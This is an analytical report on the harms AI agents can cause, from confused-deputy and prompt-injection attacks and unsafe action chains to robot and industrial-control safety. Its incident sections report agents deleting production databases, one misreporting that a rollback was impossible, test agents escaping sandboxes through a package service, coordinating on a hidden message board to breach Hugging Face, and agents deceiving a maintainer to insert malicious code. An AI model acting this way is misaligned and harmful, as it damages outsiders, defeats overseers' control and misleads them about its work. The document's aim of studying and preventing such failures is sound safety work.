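The steps overlap more than the table suggests. An agent that can only read data exposes it only to those who receive its output, so the summariser leaks data only if a clerk forwards its summary, while an agent that can send email can leak data by itself. An agent with write access can also destroy a database by replacing its records with blanks. Administrative access is worse mainly because it often extends to the backups, activity logs and access rules that the company would need to recover. An agent without administrative access can still halt a service. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent stuck in a loop may use up a cloud system's computing capacity.

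An agent with access to outside networks can harm other organizations as well as the company using it. The company can restore its own database, but it has no control over a supplier's backups. The clerk who approves the agent's action also cannot consent on the supplier's behalf.

### The confused deputy

In the confused deputy problem, a program with legitimate privileges uses them for someone who lacks them. Suppose a supplier wants to know what the company pays rival suppliers. The supplier has no account on the company's database, so the database would reject a direct request. The assistant has an account because clerks ask it about every supplier.

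The supplier emails a document that includes a request for a price comparison. When a clerk tells the assistant to deal with the day's post, the model may also act on the supplier's request, as in any prompt injection. It writes a database query, and the database returns the prices after checking that the query came from a valid account. The assistant then includes the prices in its reply to the supplier.

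The database's check works as designed, but it establishes only which account sent the query, not whose instructions the agent was following. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider identity checks ineffective against such attacks. They call the result implicit privilege escalation, because the outsider can use the agent's powers without logging in.

Data can also leak without any hidden text. A junior clerk who isn't allowed to see salaries could ask a shared assistant that has access to them. The company can prevent this by running each request with the permissions of the person who made it. This is less effective against the supplier, because the clerk who handles the post may well be allowed to see the prices.

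Zhang and colleagues recommend recording which sources led to each action, so that software can stop actions that began with an untrusted source. But much of an agent's legitimate work also begins with untrusted sources, such as an invoice, which is a request from an outsider to send money.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An unsafe action chain is a series of steps that are each permitted but cause harm in combination. Zhang and colleagues describe a banking agent that is allowed to read customers' transaction histories and send emails. Both permissions are reasonable, since customers ask about their payments and want written replies. But the agent causes harm if it reads a customer's history and emails it to a third party.

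A filter that checks each action separately approves a query and then an email, each permitted on its own, without detecting that the email sends text from a confidential record to someone other than the customer. To detect this, the filter has to take account of what the agent has already read, as the stricter of Waghmare and Sufi's two approval rules did. Otherwise, it can only allow both kinds of action or forbid one of them, and forbidding either would stop the agent from doing its job.

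A filter that stores earlier steps can still fail to link the email to the transactions the agent read. The agent may summarise the transactions, so that no sentence in the email matches the record. The steps may also be days apart, or one agent may read the transactions and another send the email.

The order of the steps can also matter. Deleting an old backup and updating a system are both routine, but if the agent deletes the backup first and the update fails, there is no backup to restore from. A missing step is even harder to catch, because a filter that inspects actions has nothing to inspect when the agent skips one. Zhang and colleagues mention financial workflows in which an agent leaves out a risk check.

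Another language model could review the whole sequence. Zhang and colleagues cite R-Judge, a test in which GPT-4 often failed to recognise such risks, for example when an agent downloaded medical records and forwarded them without verifying the recipient's identity. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence of how well current models would review such sequences.

### Mistakes with valid credentials

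An agent can also do serious damage with one mistaken command. For instance, an agent with valid credentials for a live database may mistake it for a test copy and issue a correctly written deletion command, which the database carries out. Security software that looks for the signatures of known malicious programs finds none, because the command comes from an authorised account.

Long tasks give an agent more chances to lose track of the facts. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a shopping agent starts with a $50 price limit, forgets it by the fifth step and buys the wrong product. A coding agent could similarly lose track of which database it is allowed to change.

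Security researchers have paid much more attention to deceptive inputs than to harmful actions. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers published between 2023 and 2025. About 66% dealt with weaknesses in how agents take in information, such as prompt injection, and only four (4.7%) with weaknesses in how agents act, such as tool misuse and escape from isolated environments. The reviewers think this split is out of line with real-world risk. The count may exaggerate the gap, because they classified each paper by its primary vulnerability, and many prompt injection studies end with a harmful tool call. But the best-known accidents in ordinary use involved no reported attacker.

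### Three accidents in ordinary use

In July 2025, a Replit agent working for the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin deleted a production database, the live database a business depends on rather than a development copy. Besides declaring a freeze on changes, Lemkin had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). This instruction nominally put a human in the loop, but it was only text in the model's input, and the software did not make the agent wait for an answer. The agent also had more access than it needed. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted production data and said this should never be possible.

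The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data, as posts reproduced by LatestLY show. The Stack's description of the rollback feature explicitly includes database changes. The agent's false answer was an information harm on top of the infrastructure harm, and it could have been the more serious of the two, because Lemkin might have lost the data permanently if he had believed it.

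The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates an explanation of its behaviour in the same way as any other text. Replit's response is better evidence of the cause. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan without touching live code.

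The cause of the Kiro interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 is disputed. The Standard, summarising a *Financial Times* report, says engineers let the agent make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, "not AI". It says the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

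The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon explains why the deletion was possible and the *Financial Times* explains how it came about. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could have caused the same interruption. But an engineer would probably not fix a bug by deleting the whole environment, so the access controls are only part of the explanation. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the agents reportedly had an operator's permissions and that AWS required a second engineer's review only after the incident. That change suggests that AWS also saw a problem with oversight.

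The third accident did more damage. PocketOS is a start-up whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, the agent used a token with broad permissions, a kind of password for programs, to delete a storage volume at the company's cloud provider, Railway. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that this one request deleted the production database and all volume-level backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that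 the outage lasted 30 hours.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, reproduces the request. It is an ordinary deletion command with a token attached, and contains nothing that a malicious-code filter would recognise. Railway's software did not ask anyone to confirm it. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a request from a program took effect at once. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since given programs the same 48 hours. Until then, how easily a deletion could be undone depended on how the request arrived, which a reversibility rating for "delete volume" would not show.

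PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as the live data, so they could help after a mistaken edit but not after the loss of the volume. The company began rebuilding its records by hand before Railway recovered the data. Crane blamed the permissions, the missing confirmation and the shared storage more than the model.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Two incidents in July 2026 began during tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. The more damaging one started at OpenAI and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI (2026) says it ran the test without the filters that block high-risk hacking in its public products, to measure the models' full ability.

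The agents' permissions were fairly narrow. They worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and had no direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, an internal service that fetched packages for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around these limits. Agents used Artifactory as a message board by leaving files there that other agents could read. They also exploited a flaw to make Artifactory send internet requests on their behalf. This was a confused deputy attack with an ordinary program as the deputy, because the agents used internet access that Artifactory had and they did not.

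Once online, the agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them together with unknown flaws in the company's software. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises the damage described in OpenAI's technical report. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset and used accounts on four other services unrelated to the test.

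Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with public models or datasets. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and advised users to replace theirs. These steps restored control of the systems but could not undo the copying of private data.

The agents could have done much more damage, because they had the equivalent of administrator rights over several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They mostly copied data because they were looking for test answers, so their goal shaped the outcome as much as their permissions did. The clearest disruption to a service was at OpenAI itself, where heavy agent activity had already taken Artifactory offline on 4 July. Nothing suggests that the agents intended this.

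#### Nine weeks without effective oversight

The first note on the message board dates from 12 May. An internal team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers handling the July outage did not know about the board or did not grasp its importance. They rebuilt Artifactory, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists OpenAI's failure to act on such signs as a central finding of the company's technical report.

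OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and disclosed it publicly. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

Agents were also giving each other permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the evaluation organisation METR and a contractor for Redwood Research, describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, says about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In OpenAI's account, one agent told the others to wait while it prepared to copy a dataset, and they waited. Another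 agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised, and paused. A third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Under an approval rule that does not specify a human approver, that message could count as approval.

The tasks encouraged persistence. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already worked out the flag from published code but expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so much of the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

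OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The intrusion may therefore not be typical of customers' agents, although guardrails might detect an attack too late to stop it. Even though this was a test, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part and had to clean up a real intrusion.

### The AISI test

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had targeted outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. Unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out of isolation to get online.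 AISI had also not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought the instruction necessary.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures shouldn't be read as failure rates, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

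In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, but if they had agreed, the code could have reached people who installed the software. Another member of the public became suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects, and it worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

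The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring then detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. They could have intervened at any time, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. Outsiders whom the agent was trying to deceive prevented the worst outcome. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

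Difficult tasks may also have contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also went outside their permitted scope in runs with correct instructions, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

The two tests also suggest that permissions do not always fix an agent's action-space. AISI's agents had internet access from the start and did no known lasting damage, while OpenAI's agents started without access, obtained it and broke into another company. If an agent is good at hacking, a list of its permissions may leave out the most dangerous things it can do.

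### Autonomy, permissions or backups

Changing one condition at a time gives a rough idea of what mattered in each case. The table's entries are judgements based on the published accounts.

| Incident | A person approves the harmful action first | Narrower permissions or stronger isolation | Better backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Would probably have prevented the deletion, if the software enforced it | Would have prevented it | Little difference, since the rollback worked |
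| AWS and Kiro | Would probably have prevented the interruption | Would have prevented it | Perhaps a faster recovery |
| PocketOS | Might have prevented the deletion, if the person noticed that the volume was live | Would have prevented it | The same deletion, but a much shorter outage |
| Hugging Face | Impractical for every action, but useful at the first outside connection | Would have prevented it if the isolation had held | No help with copied data |
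| AISI | Would probably have stopped the contact with the maintainer | Would have prevented it | No help against deception |

The agents' permissions best explain the three accidents. In two of them, an agent working on a development or staging system could also change the live system, and in the third, an agent had an operator's permissions. The agents' autonomy explains why nobody caught the mistakes in time. The accidents required both, but the permissions were easier to correct. Two of the three companies could have limited them without making the agent ask for approval at every step of its assigned task.

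The Replit and PocketOS agents both deleted a live database, but recovery differed because of backups. Lemkin could restore an earlier version, whereas the request that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted its nearest backups. Vanlightly, a software engineer who discusses the Replit case alongside one in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files, treats remediation as a separate problem from preventing the error. The PocketOS case supports this distinction, because a separate backup would have shortened the outage even if the agent had made the same mistake.

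At Hugging Face, the long period without effective supervision matters more. OpenAI had already restricted the agents' permissions, but the restrictions failed and the agents kept working for days. Approving each action was never realistic, because Hugging Face's log contains more than 17,000 events and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 47 hours. A rule that stopped any run as soon as it reached the internet would have required far less attention. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in May, almost seven weeks before the intrusion, so the company knew enough by then to apply such a rule.

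At AISI, open internet access and the lack of live monitoring seem about equally important. Limiting the agents to a few approved download sites would have kept them away from the maintainer. Someone watching the runs could have done the same if they had recognised the false identities early enough.

The five incidents suggest that the invoice company should limit the payer's credentials to the records it needs, enforce the clerk's approval in software, and keep backups under an account that the payer cannot use. They cannot show how common each cause is, because a deletion that an approver refuses rarely makes the news.

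## From software actions to physical damage and injury

The company can usually undo the payer's worst mistakes by restoring a database from a backup, but it can't undo the door controller's worst mistake, which is to crush a driver's hand. The door reaches the driver within seconds of the command. The driver works for a haulage firm and never agreed to stand under a door that a language model operates.

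These differences are matters of degree. The company can replace a dented door, while some leaks are permanent. The people who lost Amazon's cloud service had not agreed to the risk either. But a company that leaks a password often has time to change it before a thief uses it, while people have almost no time to react to a falling door.

### Four routes to an injury

An agent can hurt people by controlling a robot, but also by writing code that a machine runs later, disrupting a service that people depend on, or giving somebody bad information.

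| Route | How an injury could happen | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a machine | The model takes the wrong delivery as complete, the software sends the command, and the door comes down on a driver | The software rejects the command, a sensor stops the motor, or someone presses the emergency stop |
| Writing control code | The agent writes a new program for the door and omits the sensor check, an engineer installs it, and weeks later the door closes on a driver | A reviewer or checking program finds the omission, a trial run exposes it, or a separate safety circuit stops the door |
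| Disrupting a network or service | An attacker's agent steals a password and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient's treatment comes too late | The stolen password opens nothing important, staff switch to paper records, or another hospital takes the patient |
| Informing a person | The agent reports that the doorway is clear, and a worker lowers the door by hand without looking | The worker looks, or a colleague shouts |

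The time available to stop the harm varies widely. Someone who notices the danger soon enough can disconnect the door controller. Disconnecting an agent that wrote faulty control code last month does not help, because the machine now runs the code by itself. An approval rule also works differently for such code, because the engineer approves the program once, before anyone knows who will be standing in the doorway when the fault appears.

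One event can lead to physical harm by several of these routes. An agent that breaks into a factory's network might rewrite the control code, or falsify a reading so that an operator opens the wrong valve.

### Safeguards that do not depend on the model

Engineers have long assumed that a machine's control program will sometimes be wrong, so they add devices that limit the machine regardless of its program. One such device, an interlock, prevents movement unless a certain condition holds. At the warehouse, a light beam could cross the doorway, and a relay could cut the motor's power and apply a brake whenever something blocks the beam. The door would then stay still while the beam was blocked, even if the model sent the command to lower it. The beam has to act on the motor directly, because the model could misread a signal from it.

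A limit on speed or force makes contact less harmful when it does happen. The energy of a moving part depends on the square of its speed:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A robot arm with 20 kg of moving parts has 10 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second, but only about 0.6 joules at a quarter of that speed. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) points to existing standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218-1 covers the hazards of industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066 gives guidance on limiting the power and force of robots that work beside people. Both come from traditional automation, but they apply just as well when a language model chooses the movements, because the same impact causes the same injury whatever software controls the robot.

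Force limits do not account for what the robot is holding. An arm too weak to bruise anyone can still hand a child a cup of hot coffee, an example from Jindal and colleagues. The robot avoids that accident only if its model or a person identifies the danger.

An emergency stop works only if someone is close enough to press it, and some robots are unsafe when they stop. In a simulation in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot collapsed when it received no commands. A real one could fall on the person who pressed the button. A legged robot therefore needs a controlled stop, such as sitting down, before it loses power.

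#### Why the model cannot be the emergency stop

Speed is the main reason to keep these devices separate from the model. In Berman and colleagues' tests, a language model usually took 5 to 15 seconds to respond to one or two images, and often 15 to 60 seconds when it reasoned at length. The distance a robot has to keep from an approaching person is roughly

distance = (person's speed + robot's speed) × reaction time + braking distance

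If a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves towards the person at 0.5 metres per second, the gap closes at 2.1 metres per second. Not counting braking distance, a relay that reacts in a tenth of a second needs 21 centimetres, and a model that reacts in 5 seconds needs 10.5 metres, which is more room than most workplaces have. Models that run on the robot can respond faster than these remotely hosted ones, but they would need to be about 50 times faster to match the relay.

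*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a Google DeepMind model that plans a robot's tasks, can detect someone coming too close and bring the robot to a safe stop. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and it doesn't present such stops as a replacement for conventional safeguards. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury.

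A stop that sometimes fails is still useful as an extra layer. If the model fails to detect a person once in 100 approaches and the beam fails once in 10,000, both fail together once in a million if the failures are independent. The failures aren't independent if the beam and the model's camera share a power supply, or if the company removes the beam because the model seems reliable.

In March 2018, before language models drove anything, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car had automatic emergency braking from its manufacturer, but US investigators found that it was off while Uber's system was in control. The car also had a human on the loop, a person behind the wheel who was there to take over, but that person was not watching the road and did not act in time.

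### From AutoRT to tests of household robots

Most of the studies that Zhang and colleagues cite on physical danger were done for other purposes. They cite AutoRT to warn that robots without built-in safety rules may injure people, but AutoRT was a project to collect training data. Models proposed tasks for more than 20 robots in several buildings and screened the tasks against a written "constitution". The robots also stopped when the force on their joints passed a limit, and a supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight. AutoRT is therefore better evidence of how to run such robots carefully than of how often they injure people.

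Zhang and colleagues also cite ChatScene as showing a potential risk in autonomous driving, but ChatScene is a safety tool. It generates dangerous traffic situations in a simulator so that developers can test and train self-driving systems on them. The navigation study did test an attack, in which an object such as a poster misled an agent, but it measured detours, not collisions.

More recent work directly tests how agents handle physical danger, though nearly always in simulation or with written scenarios. SafeAgentBench, from 2024, tests whether a household agent recognises and refuses dangerous instructions. Later benchmarks more often give the agent a harmless instruction in a dangerous setting.

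#### A knife on the table

Tao Zhang's group, which did not develop the three-level framework, gives the example of telling a robot to put down a knife because a child is nearby. A robot that leaves the knife on the table has followed the instruction, but the child can reach the knife. The safe plan is to open a drawer, put the knife inside and close it. A filter that checks only the instruction would allow both plans.

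Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, built DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 robot planning tasks. The tasks include rules that define when an action is dangerous, for example when a robot puts a knife on a table with a child near it. The model is given the situation but not the rules. A program then checks whether the model's plan reaches the goal and whether it breaks a rule, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

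The study measures two abilities separately. Feasibility (F) is the share of tasks for which the model's plan reaches the goal. Safety intention (SI) is the share in which the model avoids the danger, whether or not the plan would work. Across 23 models, the share of plans that both worked and were safe was close to F × SI, so the share that worked but were dangerous is roughly F × (1 − SI). The last column applies this second formula to results on the 1,044 harder tasks.

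| Model | Feasibility | Safety intention | Working but dangerous plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% | 28% |
| GPT-5 at high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 19% |

The larger Llama model avoids danger better than the smaller one, but it produces more than 80 times as many plans that are both workable and dangerous, because the smaller one rarely produces a workable plan. Better planning makes a robot more dangerous unless its awareness of danger improves enough to compensate. Among the 18 open models tested, plan feasibility rose about six times as fast with model size as safety intention did. This gap is not inevitable, since GPT-5 and two Gemini models had much higher safety intention than the rest.

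The formula probably understates the danger of weak planners. A real robot that follows an unworkable plan may carry out four steps before failing at the fifth, and one of those four could be dangerous.

A longer list of available actions also made planning less safe. When Zhang, Qu and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant, harmless actions to the tasks, the safety rate across seven models fell by 37.9%. If the result holds for real robots, removing unused actions would make planning safer even when none of them is dangerous.

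None of these percentages is an injury rate. DESPITE also counts social and privacy violations as dangers, including a delivery robot interrupting a church service. One of its examples of an unsafe plan is adding salt to a dish without checking how salty it already is.

#### Twelve hazards in one kitchen

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) uses more cluttered scenes, with an average of 96 objects and 12 hazards. Most earlier tests for which the paper gives figures had one or two hazards. In one task, the agent has to microwave a slice of potato on a plate. There is a metal spoon in the microwave, one of the plates is metal, one potato is past its date, and the sink and stove must be off at the end.

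Models first judged whether 1,000 single actions were safe, then planned 243 complete tasks. Several models identified more than 90% of the unsafe actions, but the best planner, Gemini-3-pro, completed only 78% of the tasks safely, and no other model reached 65%. Gemini-3-pro had identified 99% of the unsafe single actions, so it could detect them in isolation but did not reliably avoid them over a long task. It had also wrongly rejected almost a quarter of the safe actions. A robot with that error rate would often stop unnecessarily, and its owner might be tempted to turn the warnings off.

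About seven of the 12 hazards in a typical scene concern what the robot leaves behind, such as an open cupboard or fridge door. This explains part of the gap, because one door left open makes a task unsafe. Farag and colleagues do rate each type of hazard for severity, unlike the earlier benchmarks in their comparison. Two language models supplied the ratings, and three human judges agreed with the ranking in 28 of 30 comparisons.

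The agents received a perfect written description of each scene, whereas a robot with a camera might not notice the spoon at all. Developers have also replaced most of the models in both studies, so the scores are out of date. The gap between recognising a danger and planning around it may persist, because other tests have found it too. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the 9,900-instruction AGENTSAFE benchmark showed that many agents perceive hazards without acting on them.

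One remedy is a separate guardrail such as *EMBGuard* (2026), which assesses the physical risk of an agent's actions so that the agent only has to carry out the task. This division is sensible, but the guardrail is also a model and can be wrong.

#### Accidents from hospital records

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks draw on real injuries recorded by the emergency departments of about 100 US hospitals. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first benchmark, and Jindal and colleagues used the same source for ASIMOV-2.0. In one case, a three-year-old has taken a pill from a grandmother's pill case. The model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity, and say whether telling the grandmother would reduce the risk.

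The best models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in about 92% of written scenarios. With video, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. The models also had to estimate the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an accident. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human judges in 56% of the videos, though that is a fairly generous margin for an accident as fast as a child's fall.

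In another part of the test, each model was given the limits of its robot body, such as the heaviest object it could lift, and asked to point to objects it could safely handle. Models broke the stated limits in 39% to 75% of cases. The smaller, faster models, which are more likely to run on board a robot, generally scored lower on the safety tests than the large ones.

Later versions of ASIMOV test agents more directly. Parada describes ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses an unsafe tool call and asks a person for help when it is unsure. As with chatbots, people can phrase a request so that a robot's model does something it should refuse. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a public test for this weakness.

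### Robots in an office and two car factories

The danger from a model that controls machines depends on how well it can control them. Berman and colleagues connected several general-purpose language models to simulated and real robots in different ways, and the method of connection affected performance about as much as the choice of model. When the models had to move a simulated robot arm themselves, the best completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The models did far better when a specialised movement program proposed each motion and the language model accepted or changed it.

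Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it was given a cursor that identified an object in the camera image and gave its distance. The cursor doesn't move anything, so someone reviewing the agent's permissions would probably class it as harmless. Berman and colleagues conclude that safety tests should treat the model's access to tools as part of the system, and that developers need better ways to let a robot affect some objects but not others.

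The researchers also tested a real four-legged robot in an office. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small bin ahead, misclassified it as out of the way, and walked the robot into it. The robot's leg caught on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers, who were close by, stopped the robot. Grok 4.1 Fast, which had to find a table, mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and made the robot charge at the door. The researchers stopped that run too, before anything broke. These trials were informal and give no failure rate, but they show how an error in perception becomes a physical movement.

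Humanoid robots are harder to control. No model in Berman and colleagues' tests could get a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to stand up from the floor. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since introduced a test in which leading models control a simulated robot of the same type in ten household and industrial tasks.

Models built for robots are further ahead. Infobae reports that in November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and a pilot that ran Apollo 2 humanoids on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked metal brackets from bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed, and succeeded 96% of the time. At that rate, a robot that handles 500 brackets a day makes 20 mistakes. Presumably, nearly all of these would involve putting a bracket in the wrong slot or dropping it, so the success rate is of little use for estimating the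 risk of injury.

Google DeepMind also tested safety more directly. With a new method that checks the robot's reasoning as it moves, safe completion of tasks rose by 43% with people nearby and 33% with obstacles nearby. The starting rates are unstated, so readers can't tell how often the robot still behaved unsafely. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* adds that the model runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands. This delay is another reason to keep the emergency stop on the robot.

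Few machines work this way yet. Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots in use follow scripted routines or a remote operator, so confirmed injuries from robots under a language model's control are hard to find. In 2025 Jindal and colleagues wrote that data on accidents caused by physical AI were scarce, and gave this as a reason to build tests from ordinary hospital records. The Uber death is confirmed, but no language model was involved. The bin and glass door incidents are also confirmed, but nobody was injured. Most claims about injuries by language-model robots are therefore projections from tests. The lack of cases might mean that the safeguards work, but it might equally mean that there are few such robots or that nobody recorded which software a machine was running.

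### Control code that runs after the agent has finished

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) control many industrial machines. These small, rugged computers read sensors and switch motors and valves in a constantly repeating cycle. An agent that writes PLC code affects the machine only through that program, and a mistake in the code has no physical effect until the conditions that trigger it occur.

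Suppose the company asks an agent to rewrite the program for the warehouse door. A safe version might include the line

lower_door := delivery_complete AND NOT beam_blocked

and a dangerous one might be

lower_door := delivery_complete

The two versions behave differently only when somebody is in the doorway, so an engineer testing with an empty doorway could watch the dangerous version close the door correctly 50 times and approve it.

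Formal verification can catch such a mistake. A program checks every possible combination of inputs, or proves something about all of them at once, to establish whether the code can ever break a stated rule. Agents4PLC, which Zhang and colleagues cite for the danger to machinery, studied this safeguard. Its agents verified the PLC code they wrote, and no machine overheated.

*SemaPLC* (2026) describes an agent whose code has to pass verification, and *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes one that takes account of the plant where the code will run. Knowledge of the plant matters because verification can only check code against rules that somebody has written down. If the rules for the door cover motor temperature and opening height but not the beam, the dangerous line of code passes. An agent that writes both the code and the rules could leave the beam out of both.

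Besides verifying the code, the company can therefore have an engineer write the safety rules without the agent's help and deliberately block the beam during the trial run. The relay on the motor should also stay outside the PLC program, so that rewriting the program cannot remove it. The relay would make the dangerous line of code harmless, but the company might then never discover it.

### Attacks on essential services

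An attacker can use an agent to cause physical harm through other people's computers. The agent can do this directly by gaining access to the controllers of a power station or factory and making the machines malfunction. It can also cause harm indirectly. A hospital that loses its patient records may have to postpone operations or send ambulances elsewhere, and these delays can harm patients who need urgent care.

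Warnings about such attacks became more specific in late 2026. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports a 5 December announcement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that hackers were using AI tools for several stages of an intrusion, with little human involvement. Since at least October, their campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. A longer FBI notice, summarised in Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*, describes a tool called ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against organisations in many sectors, including energy, health care and manufacturing. It can cut the time from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to less than three hours.

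Three hours is much longer than a door takes to fall, but it still gives a security team little time to respond. An attack that starts at midnight could be over before the day shift arrives.

The damage in both reports is nearly all information harm. Attackers stole data and tried to log in to other organisations' accounts, and an attack on a South Korean financial institution reportedly exposed the personal details of about 67,000 people. Neither report describes a power cut, a damaged machine or an injury. An energy company listed as a target may have lost only its customers' addresses. The warnings are good evidence that AI helps attackers enter organisations that run essential services, but they provide little evidence about what happens to those services afterwards.

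An attacker who controls an office computer usually needs several more steps to reach a turbine. Many plants separate the two networks, and a safety controller can shut down a machine that leaves its normal range even if the attacker controls the ordinary program. That protection depends on keeping the safety controller out of the attacker's reach too. In 2017, attackers working without language models installed malware now known as Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the intrusion. Better-written malware might have disabled the safeguard without anyone noticing.

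A hospital's most useful safeguard may be the ability to work without computers for a day. Paper charts, a generator and an agreement with a neighbouring hospital can prevent injuries to patients when a service is lost, although they don't stop an intrusion. They work equally well whether the cause is an attacker, an agent's mistaken deletion or a flood.

### When a person acts on the output

In the oldest of the four routes, the system uses no tools and a person carries out the harmful action, as when a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose and the patient does. That person is often a safeguard, because they can check for danger before acting. A warehouse worker, for example, can look at the doorway before lowering the door.

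A reader's judgement is a weaker safeguard when the reader trusts the system more than that judgement, or is in no condition to doubt the system. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in a Florida court in 2024, Megan Garcia alleged that conversations with a chatbot contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. An allegation doesn't establish the cause of a death, and suicide seldom has only one cause. But if the conversations did contribute, then a system with no tools and a very small action space played a part in a death.

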